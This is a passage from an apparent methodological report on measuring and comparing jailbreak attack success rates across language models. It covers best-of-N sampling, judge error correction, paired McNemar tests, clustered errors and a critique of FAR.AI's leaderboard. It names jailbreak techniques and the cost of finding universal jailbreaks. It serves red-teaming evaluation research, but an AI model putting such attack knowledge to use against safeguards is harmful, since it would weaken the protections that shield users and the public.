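Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They sampled each of the 12 combinations 10,000 times per request to measure ASR@1000 accurately, then used SABER to predict it from 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points and the largest was 6.05. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It fails because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts,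 but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

These results depend on two assumptions. The first is the beta distribution, which fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations. This distribution also implies that every request breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so that ASR@N levels off at 1 − π, but nobody can tell from a finite log whether a request is unbreakable or has a very small success probability.

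The second assumption is that attempts on a request are independent and equally likely to succeed. This is reasonable for a script that keeps sampling but wrong for a person who learns from each refusal, so SABER's accuracy in this test is little reason to trust it on competition logs.

#### Curves that cross

In the same experiments, two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini switched rank as the number of attempts grew. One attack uses a model trained to write adversarial text, and the other makes random changes to a request's spelling. At one attempt, the trained attack had the higher success rate, about 27% against 15% according to the fitted curves. By the 15th attempt the random changes had overtaken it, and by 1,000 attempts they had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack.

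The published figures also imply that the rates for two models cross, which the paper doesn't discuss. This table covers the attack with random spelling changes. The one-attempt rates are calculated from the fitted parameters as a / (a + b), and the others are measured.

| Judge | Attempts | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 1 | 15% | 5% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 1,000 | 92.6% | 97.6% |
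| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 13% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,000 | 88.6% | 88.0% |

According to the classifier, Llama is much safer at one attempt and somewhat less safe at 1,000, and the fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts. When GPT-4.1-mini is the judge, and so also grades its own responses, Llama loses its safety advantage but doesn't clearly become less safe. The choice of judge can therefore affect whether two curves cross, so the number of attempts and the judge can't be treated as separate problems.

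### Best of 392 against one

Papers that introduce a new attack often give it more attempts than the attacks it is compared with. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established one. The new method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the best of the 392. The established method optimised its attack on each request for 500 steps but then sampled only one response.

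A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two rates estimate different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show which method is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 tries as well, using the intermediate versions from its 500 steps.

They also tested repetition without any attack by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little. A log of elaborate attacks with many tries may mostly record how a model responds to being asked repeatedly.

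### Reporting only the best configuration

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the prompt template, and many papers publish only the result for the best combination. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 combinations of settings for an attack that disguises requests in an invented encoding, using the same 100 requests each time. Against Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests and the average one on 15.9%, while every request succeeded with at least one combination.

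They propose publishing two further figures with the best ASR:

- Variant Sensitivity Measure = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR. This is 0 if all settings work equally well, and 0.80 in the Mistral example.
- Union Coverage = the share of requests that at least one setting broke, here 100%.

Both measures depend on which settings the researchers chose to include, so they aren't fixed properties of an attack either. Adding 20 useless settings would raise the first measure without changing the threat. Union Coverage also grows with the number of settings, for the same reason that ASR@N grows with N.

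Picking the highest of many results also inflates the reported success rate. Suppose 36 settings all had a true success rate of 50%, and researchers tested each on 100 requests with independent results. The highest measured rate would be about 60% by chance. A source that tried 36 settings on one model and three on another would therefore bias the comparison in favour of the second, even if it published one ASR for each.

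Settings can also hide a difference in the number of attempts. Maple and colleagues ran a second attack, in which another model rewrites the request after each refusal, for up to three rounds. The results for their strongest template were:

| Rounds | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 35% |
| 2 | 47% | 61% |
| 3 | 69% | 75% |

Qwen has the higher rate in every row, as it does with the other two templates. But if one source had allowed three rounds on Mistral and a different source had allowed two on Qwen, a table of published results would list 69% for Mistral and 61% for Qwen, and Mistral would look less safe.

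For each of the two attacks, Mistral and Qwen rank in the same order whether we compare the best, the mean or the union. Best-configuration reporting therefore exaggerated the success rates here but didn't change which model looked safer. That depended on the attack. Mistral was much more vulnerable than Qwen to the encoding attack (81% against 52% with the best settings), perhaps because Qwen3-0.6B is so small that it often couldn't follow the encoding.

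### How a judge's errors change the rate

Suppose both models get the same number of attempts, and a judge marks each result. Let α again be the true success probability. Two error rates describe the judge:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it also marks as successes.

Real successes then add TPR × α to the measured rate, and failures add FPR × (1 − α):

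expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on models X and Y, subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

ASR_X − ASR_Y = (TPR − FPR) × (α_X − α_Y).

If a single judge has the same error rates on both models and its TPR is higher than its FPR, it shrinks the gap between the models but can't reverse it, except by chance. It can reverse the gap if its error rates differ between the models.

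This can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success probability | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
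| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the real successes on X and counts more failed attacks on Y as successes. These errors create a 14-point gap that is unrelated to the models' safety, and a larger log would make the gap look more certain without correcting it.

Judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another found that language models acting as judges favour their own output. In a third, the measured ASR fell as responses got longer. Adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless, so the judge's errors probably varied with length. Some models also write much longer answers than others.

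False positives matter most for the safest models. If a model's true rate is 0.5% and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the expected ASR is 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the recorded successes are false. A model with twice the true rate, 1%, would have an expected ASR of 1.9%, which is only about a third higher.

Errors also build up over repeated attempts. If a model refuses every time and the judge wrongly marks 1% of its responses as successes, the chance of at least one false success is 63% after 100 responses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B and had three judges assess the responses. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% for all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% for a judge that looked for refusal phrases, 80% for a trained classifier and 50% for a language model. In an informal check by hand, it was about 42%.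 Repetition exposed some real unsafe behaviour, but many of the other "successes" were incoherent text with no refusal.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the error rates are known, the formula can be inverted:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. People label a sample of each model's responses, and the analyst uses the labels to estimate TPR and FPR for each model separately. The correction then gives comparable estimates. In the example above, it gives (46 − 16) / (76 − 16) = 50% for X and (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 50% for Y. Using average error rates for both models would still produce a false gap between them.

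The correction becomes unstable when TPR is close to FPR, because it divides by the difference between them. A 2-point error in the ASR becomes a 3.3-point error in α if the difference is 60 points, and a 20-point error if it is 10 points. The estimate of α can even be negative.

The correction is also unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose the measured ASR is 3%, the TPR is 90%, and the judge marked as successes 4 of 200 attacks that people had labelled as failures. The estimated FPR is then 2%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The corrected rate is 1.1%, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no real successes.

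If the labelled responses come from the same log, the analyst can avoid the division by sampling separately from the responses the judge marked as successes and those it marked as failures. People then check what share of each sample really succeeded. Suppose the judge marked 300 of 10,000 responses as successes. People check 200 of these and find that 120 are real, then check 500 of the others and find no real successes. The estimated success rate is 60% of 3%, or 1.8%. But finding none in 500 is compatible with up to about 0.6% of the others being real successes, so the real rate could be as high as 2.4%. Most of the checking should therefore go to the responses the judge marked as failures, even though people are least inclined to read them.

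Both methods need a clear definition of success. If two labellers disagree about what counts as harmful, there is no single TPR to estimate. For success rates within N tries, people also have to check the result of the whole procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 responses tends to select the one most likely to fool the judge, so error rates measured on randomly chosen responses would be too low.

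#### Judges that change their minds

A language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open-weight models and compared two rules for counting an attack as successful. One rule required a single harmful verdict, and the other required ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. The two rules gave the same rates when the judge's temperature was set to zero.

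Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate success rates, but this doesn't follow, because requiring ten unanimous verdicts makes an error in the other direction. A judge that recognises a real success 95% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A majority vote would reduce the randomness without this bias. Still, a pool that mixed logs judged by single verdicts with logs judged by unanimous ones would contain false gaps of this size. The attacks ranked in the same order under both rules, though the study used only ten harmful requests, too few to rule out smaller changes.

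### Reversals among attacks

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much judges can disagree about attacks. They tried each of eight attacks with 50 requests on three models, which gave 150 cases per attack. The first judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether a response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

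| Kind of attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's final responses and found that 31 translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Such a response contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker. The language model judge is therefore much more accurate for this attack.

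The classifier was far more lenient than the language model on translation and far stricter on fictional scenarios, so no single factor could convert one judge's rates into the other's.

In a separate test on the model Vicuna-7B, with the language model as judge, changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. At first, rewriting the request used five parallel searches with up to 25 responses in total and succeeded on 64% of requests, while the fictional scenario used one response and succeeded on 32%. When rewriting used one search with up to five responses and the fictional scenario used five responses, the rates were 16% and 66%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of responses from the effect of losing the parallel searches. The researchers ran each version once and claim no statistical significance, but with 50 requests, a gap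 of 50 points is far too large to be due to the choice of requests.

### Reversals among models

An attack that looks strong under one judge and weak under another doesn't necessarily make one model look safer than another. Nguyen and colleagues found no reversal in the overall order of their models. Averaged over the eight attacks, their results are:

| Model | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Language model |
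| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, even though they disagreed completely about the attacks. Each model faced the same eight attacks, so a judge that is too lenient on one attack usually raises all three averages.

Results from a single attack can depend more on the choice of judge. When another model refined the requests over several rounds, the classifier gave Llama 2 the highest rate of the three models (60%, compared with 34% for Qwen3), while the language model judge gave it the lowest (8%, compared with 20% for Qwen3).

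Chouldechova and colleagues point to a similar reversal between two Claude models, in results that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2024:

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Sonnet's rate barely changed, while Haiku's rose by 40 points. Unless chance or a different definition of success explains the change in order, at least one judge must have had different error rates on the two models, because otherwise both judges would have ranked them the same way. We can't tell from the rates alone which judge was wrong. The rules may have missed many real successes on Haiku, or ChatGPT may have mistaken some of Haiku's harmless answers for compliance.

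#### How often judges disagree about models

The largest comparison suggests that judges usually agree about which models are more vulnerable. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) had two judges assess the responses of 79 models to 493 requests. One judge looked for refusal phrases and the other was GPT-4o-mini. Their average jailbreak rates were very different, at 51.3% and 22.6%, but the correlation between their rates for each model was 0.86, and between their rankings of the models it was 0.87.

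This is good evidence that either judge can separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but weaker evidence about any particular pair. If the rates are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.87 means that the judges disagree about the order of around one pair in six, or roughly 500 of the 3,081 pairs. Most of these pairs will have similar rates. The 79 models ranged from small, old open-weight models to some that refused almost everything, and a wide range makes a high correlation more likely. The judges would probably agree less often on the order of the leading models, whose rates are often within a few points of each other.

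The correlation also helps only if the same judge scores every model. The mean absolute difference between the two judges' rates for a model was 28.8 points, almost the same as the difference between their overall averages. So the judge that checked for refusal phrases must have given nearly every model the higher rate. If one source used that judge and another used GPT-4o-mini, the models in the first source would look about 29 points less safe on average, a gap larger than most real differences between competing models.

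In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety but chose not to pool their results, partly because the studies used different judges and threat models. They recommend fixing the number of attempts before testing. Declining to pool is sensible for published rates, which nobody can regrade, but too cautious for logs that keep every response, because an analyst can apply one judge to all the responses and cut the logs to a common number of attempts.

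Regrading can underestimate the attack success rate, because many attackers and scripts stop as soon as the original judge reports a success. If a stricter judge later rejects that success, the log doesn't contain the further attempts the attacker would have made. The error is larger for models on which the original judge raised more false alarms, so regrading can make those models look safer than they are.

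## Matched designs

Regrading responses corrects one difference between sources, and cutting logs to a common number of attempts corrects another. In a matched comparison, these differences don't arise because the models are tested with the same prompts, the same limit on attempts and the same judge. Organisers can also use the same attackers and test the models over the same period.

| What the models share | What this removes | What can still distort the comparison |
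| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Differences in prompt mix, including Simpson's paradox | Prompts that suit one model better than another |
| Attempt budget | The effect of extra tries | A ranking that changes at other budgets |
| Judge | Differences in leniency between judges | Error rates that vary by model |
| Period | Patches and new attacks that appear between tests | Changes to either model after the test |
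| Attackers | Differences in skill | Uneven attention, and learning during the test |

Attackers learn as they go, so the order in which they face the models matters. Suppose models A and B are equally safe. Attacks on each succeed 10% of the time, but practice on either one raises an attacker's success rate on the other to 14%. If everyone attacks A first, B looks worse by 4 percentage points. If each attacker starts with a model picked at random, both models average about 12%. Random order isn't enough if practice on A helps with B more than practice on B helps with A, but the organiser can then use only the results from each attacker's first model. Random assignment still balances skill between the two groups, but the comparison is less precise because no attacker serves as their own control.

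Attackers also should not know which model they are attacking, because they may try harder against one with a weak reputation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes public competitions with anonymous models, including one in November 2026 in which the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. Anonymity doesn't equalise effort if participants choose their own targets, but giving every attacker a fixed time on each model would equalise it.

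### Paired analysis

Suppose testers run the same 500 prompts once on each of two models.

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds on A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Fails on A | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 80 | 420 | 500 |

The success rates are 20% for A and 16% for B, a gap of 4 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing would calculate the standard error of the gap as

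√(0.20 × 0.80 / 500 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 500) = 2.4 points,

which gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 8.8 points. That is compatible with no difference.

The paired analysis starts from the difference on each prompt, which is 1 if the attack succeeds only on A, −1 if it succeeds only on B, and 0 otherwise. With b = 40 prompts of the first kind, c = 20 of the second and n = 500 in total, the standard error is

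√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √59.2 / 500 = 1.5 points.

The interval now runs from 1.0 to 7.0 points, so the paired analysis detects a difference that the unpaired one misses. Without pairing, the testers would have needed about 1,240 prompts per model for the same precision.

Pairing helps because some prompts are stronger than others against both models. An unpaired analysis treats this variation as noise, but it cancels when the analyst subtracts one result from the other on the same prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general relation:

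SE² of the gap = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation.

The correlation between the two models' results is 0.6 in this example. If attacks rarely transferred between models, as in *APort Vault*, the correlation would be near zero and pairing would gain almost nothing. The gain can also be modest on ordinary tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 knowledge questions. Pairing reduced the standard error of a gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3, but the number of significant gaps stayed at five out of 15.

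#### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for paired successes and failures is McNemar's. If the two models are equally vulnerable, a prompt that succeeds on only one of them is as likely to succeed on A as on B. The test therefore checks whether b and c differ by more than a series of coin tosses would explain:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 60 = 6.67.

This statistic has a p-value of 0.01 under a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more conservative version, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here that gives 6.02, with a p-value of 0.014.

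The 440 prompts with the same result on both models don't enter the test because they don't show which model is more vulnerable, but they do affect the size of the gap. If b and c were still 40 and 20 but the testers had used 5,000 prompts, the test would give the same p-value for a gap of only 0.4 points. Analysts should report the gap and its confidence interval along with the p-value.

Very safe models produce few discordant prompts (those that succeed on only one model), which makes the chi-square approximation unreliable. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to a binomial calculation when there are fewer than 20. The exact version of that calculation is too cautious, so *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favors the mid-p variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If five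 attacks succeed only on model A and none only on model B, the exact p-value is 0.06 and the mid-p value is 0.03.

With large test sets, the exact version can still detect very small differences. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided form to check whether making a model faster has made it less accurate, and detects drops as small as 0.3%.

#### More than two models

Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, at least one pair showed a statistically significant difference in 19% of runs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of pairs. Three of the five significant gaps between the six real models remained significant after this correction.

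In the example of 500 prompts, if A and B were two of four models being compared, the p-value of 0.01 would be too high to be significant, because the threshold for six pairwise comparisons would be 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

### Prompts and attackers come in clusters

The paired standard error of 1.5 points assumes that the 500 prompts are independent. But suppose they are really 50 harmful requests in ten wordings each. A model that resists one wording will probably resist the others, so 500 prompts contain less information than 500 separate requests would. If m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ the correlation between the differences within a family, the variance grows by a factor of about

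1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 2.8. The standard error rises to 2.6 points, so the confidence interval widens to −1.0 to 9.0 and includes zero again.

Miller gives a formula that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. If d is the difference on a prompt and d̄ is the average difference, the analyst adds up d − d̄ within each family, squares each family's total, and sums the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by n gives the clustered standard error. On real test results for single models, clustering increased Miller's standard errors by 10% on one test and tripled them on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

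#### Repeated runs

Repeating a prompt creates the tightest clusters. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a Microsoft paper from November, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated an agent that attempted each of 20 tasks 20 times. The average success rate was 0.4825 whether they averaged by task or over all 400 runs. But the standard error was 0.073 when they treated the tasks as the units and 0.025 when they treated every run as a new task. The smaller figure understates the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

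If M tasks get N runs each, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + q/(MN),

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks and q is the average variance of a single run on a given task. Only the second term shrinks with more runs. Milletarì and Kundu drew the tasks' success probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so τ² is 1/12 and q is 1/6. Going from 20 runs per task to 100 would then reduce the expected standard error only from 0.068 to 0.065, whereas going from 20 tasks to 100 would reduce it to 0.030. For someone who cares only about these 20 tasks, the first term disappears.

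#### Attackers

One person's attacks tend to share a style and a level of skill, so each attacker's attempts also form a cluster. A few dozen people did most of the attacking in the 2026 indirect prompt injection competition, so a comparison between its models relies on far fewer independent attackers than took part.

One attacker usually tries many prompt families, and many attackers try the same family. To account for this, a common method calculates the variance once clustered by attacker and once clustered by family, adds the two, and subtracts the variance clustered by attacker-family pair. It needs a few dozen attackers and a few dozen families to be reliable. With only one attacker, the data can't show how much the result would vary with another.

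### Finding matched pairs in existing logs

An analyst who has only existing logs can look for a matched comparison in them. It is best to start with the strictest match and relax it only as far as necessary.

1. **Exact prompts.** Find prompts that appear in full in both models' logs, with the same system prompt and tools and from about the same period. Regrade the responses with one judge and use the same number of attempts on each model. Then apply the paired analysis.
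2. **Strata.** Group the remaining entries by features such as request type, attack type and quarter, drop groups that contain only one model, and compare the standardised rates.
3. **Weighting.** If there are too many features for usable strata, estimate each entry's propensity score, e. This is the probability that an entry with its features is an attempt on A rather than B. Giving each of A's entries the weight (1 − e)/e makes A's log resemble B's.

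Suppose one log has 5,000 attempts on model A and another has 5,000 on model B. Exact matching might leave 400 attempts on each model, a loss of 92%. Keeping all strata that contain both models might retain 2,500 on each. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,500 attempts on A used fixed templates and 500 used adaptive attacks, while B had the reverse. To match B's mix, the analyst would have to give A's template attempts a weight of 0.25 and its adaptive attempts a weight of 4. A's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², would then be only about 770, because the 500 adaptive attempts would carry 80% of the total weight.

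Matching can lose more data than this in real studies. An analyst comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5.1 in the red-team study of Anthropic's models would have to discard the roughly 50,000 static-template attempts on Opus 4.8.

Each step also changes which attacks the result describes. Exact matches tend to be publicly circulating prompts, the ones providers are most likely to have patched their models against. The strata cover only the kinds of attack found in both sources, and weighting A's log to resemble B's describes the mix of attacks that people used on B. If the three steps give different results, the cause may be a real difference between these populations of attacks rather than an error in one of the methods.

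Matching by exact prompts can also introduce bias. Suppose an attack works 30% of the time on both models, and someone tries it on B because it succeeded on A. Among prompts that enter both logs in this way, the success rate is 100% on A and 30% on B, although the models are equally vulnerable. The analyst should leave out the success that led the attacker to reuse the prompt and count only later attempts on A. If there are none, the analyst can replay the attack afresh on both models.

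None of these steps can match on a feature that nobody recorded, such as the attackers' skill. Skill matters even when the opening prompts are identical, because experts respond better to a model's replies in later turns.

### Equal prompts or equal effort?

The main dispute about matched designs is whether fairness means giving models the same prompts or giving their attackers the same resources.

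Giving every model the same prompts makes a test easy to repeat and allows the paired analysis described above. It also prevents attackers from trying harder against one model. Most public rankings use this approach, at least in part. For example, the safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

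But a fixed set of prompts can bias the comparison. A model trained on the prompts will look safer than it is, so Gray Swan keeps the items in its 17 benchmarks private. A model can also look less safe than its competitors because the set contains attacks written for its family. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak developed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model. A set with many such attacks would put DeepSeek at a disadvantage, even if someone could write equally effective attacks on its competitors in a few hours.

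The same prompt can also be harder for one model to process than for another. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 28 jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on scientific benchmarks by an average of 33.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. A weaker model may therefore look safer on these attacks because its answers are less useful.

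Supporters of equal effort point out that real attackers change their approach when a model refuses, as participants in the 2025 competition could do until they had broken every model. They consider a test fair if it gives attackers the same time, money or number of queries for each model and measures how far they get. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that the time needed to find an attack that works across many harmful requests rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Every system in the talk eventually broke, so the final success rate would not have shown this improvement.

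Equal effort is hard to define, though. An hour of an expert's time is not equivalent to an hour of automated search, and 1,000 queries cost more on some models than on others. Attackers may also have more experience with one developer's models.

When attackers adapt their prompts to each model, the analyst can still run a paired analysis by pairing goals instead of prompts. Each attacker or automated system gets the same budget for a given harmful request on each model, and the log records whether the attack succeeded. McNemar's test can then compare the models' outcomes, paired by request.

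The two designs measure different things, and people need both. A fixed set measures how a model responds to attacks already in circulation, which is the relevant measure when an attacker copies a prompt from a forum. Equal effort is the better test for claims about determined attackers. It is also the better test for a model that does well on a fixed set, because passing such a set is weak evidence of safety. For example, GLM-5.2 resisted all of CAISI's public hijacking attacks, but tailored attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the closed US models. Gray Swan uses both designs, running fixed benchmarks on new models and holding competitions in which people can adapt their attacks.

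### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranks four models based on equal prompts. It uses 1,500 attack variants, each combining mostly public techniques. A program drew 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. FAR.AI first tried every variant on eight harmful requests in each of five domains, then gradually narrowed the set to universal jailbreaks, defined as variants that work on at least 75% of all 72 requests in a domain.

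| Model | Random variants that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided variants that were universal (of 500) | Average cost to find one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The report doesn't give the number of variants that were universal on both Grok and Gemini, but the totals limit the possible values of McNemar's statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c). In the random set, 63 variants were universal on Grok and 18 on Gemini, so b − c is 45. The number of discordant variants, b + c, is 45 if all of Gemini's universal variants were also universal on Grok, and 81 if none were. The statistic is therefore between 25 and 45, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

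The variants are not independent, however, because they are built around 23 core strategies, with about 43 random variants for each. If the differences between Grok and Gemini had a correlation of more than about 0.13 within a strategy, the lower of those two values would no longer be significant. Other results make chance an unlikely explanation. Grok also had more universal jailbreaks in the expert-guided set, and it was cheaper to break in four of the five domains. In the fifth, biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the models. (FAR.AI's announcement claims that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, which the technical report contradicts.)

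#### Were the conditions identical?

The announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that the tests of the four models were matched, but the technical report lists several differences. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three models. It also limited Gemini's responses to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 30,000 for Grok and 128,000 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The shorter limit may have truncated fewer than 0.1% of responses, so it probably made little difference.

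Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at a medium reasoning level in the first round, while Gemini and Grok ran at a high one. FAR.AI considers models easier to jailbreak at lower reasoning levels, so this should have put the two safest models at a disadvantage.

All four models ran behind their providers' safeguards. Even without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked every harmful request before Fable 5 could respond. Google's service blocked nearly all the biology requests to Gemini but almost none in the other domains. The leaderboard therefore ranks the services customers can buy, not the models without their filters.

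#### The judge's errors

People on FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses to check the automated judge. They reviewed the cases in which they and the judge disagreed, and arrived at these error rates:

| Model | Failures counted as successes | Successes missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | no successes in sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | no successes in sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
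| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The rates for Gemini and Grok are similar, and FAR.AI concludes that errors don't affect the comparison between models. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The check included only one of the four ranked models, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other three models checked are older ones from the same developers. The reviewers also didn't re-examine cases in which the judge and the first labeller agreed, so they would have missed any error that both made.

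Counting only the variants above a threshold makes the result more sensitive to small differences in how many successes the judge misses. If a variant works on 95% of requests, a judge that misses 20% of successes will record a rate of 76%, which counts as universal, while a judge that misses 25% will record 71%, which doesn't. The ratio of 63 to 18 could therefore exaggerate or understate the difference between Grok and Gemini. Misses are unlikely to explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, unless the judge missed successes much more often on those two models than on the models in the check.

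#### Attacks left out

FAR.AI excluded every method that repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack to its replies. It says these methods cost too much to run at this scale but can work particularly well against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Excluding them therefore probably makes the gap between the top two models and the bottom two look larger than it would be against a determined attacker. The dollar figures have the same limitation, since they measure the cost of searching through FAR.AI's fixed attacks, not of developing a new one.

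The leaderboard is strong evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as their providers served them in July 2026, resisted widely available attacks better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. It is reasonably good evidence that Gemini resisted those attacks better than Grok. It provides no basis for ranking Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because a test that neither model fails can't distinguish between them, however many prompts they share.

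## Combining sources with random-effects meta-analysis

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a single source, with one set of attacks and one judge. If four other sources have tested the same two models, an analyst can combine all five by meta-analysis. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook that the Cochrane organisation publishes for reviewers of medical evidence, describe two stages:

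1. Within each source, calculate the difference between the two models, using the same measure for every source.
2. Take a weighted average of these differences.

A lenient judge or an unusually skilled group of attackers affects both models in a source, so most of the effect cancels when the first stage compares the two models within that source. The effect doesn't cancel if the analyst averages each model's success rates across sources, or adds up the totals as people did in the medical disputes over nursing help and rosiglitazone.

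The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs* reports success rates of 90–99% for advanced automated attacks on open-weight models and 80–94% for black-box attacks on proprietary ones. The two ranges come from different attacks, so they can't be used to compare the models.

For the first stage, Deeks and colleagues recommend odds ratios or ratios of rates over differences in rates, because ratios tend to vary less between studies. The same is probably true of red teaming. Success rates range from under 1% in some logs to over 50% in others, and a difference of five percentage points can't occur in a source where both rates are below 1%. But odds ratios are hard to interpret and can change even without confounding. A good compromise is to combine odds ratios and then convert the result into success rates for a stated starting rate.

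### Five sources that disagree

In this invented example, each source compares model A with model B. The log odds ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of a successful attack on A to the odds on B. It is zero if the models are equally vulnerable and positive if A is more vulnerable.

| Source | Log odds ratio | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.46 | 1.66 to 3.64 |
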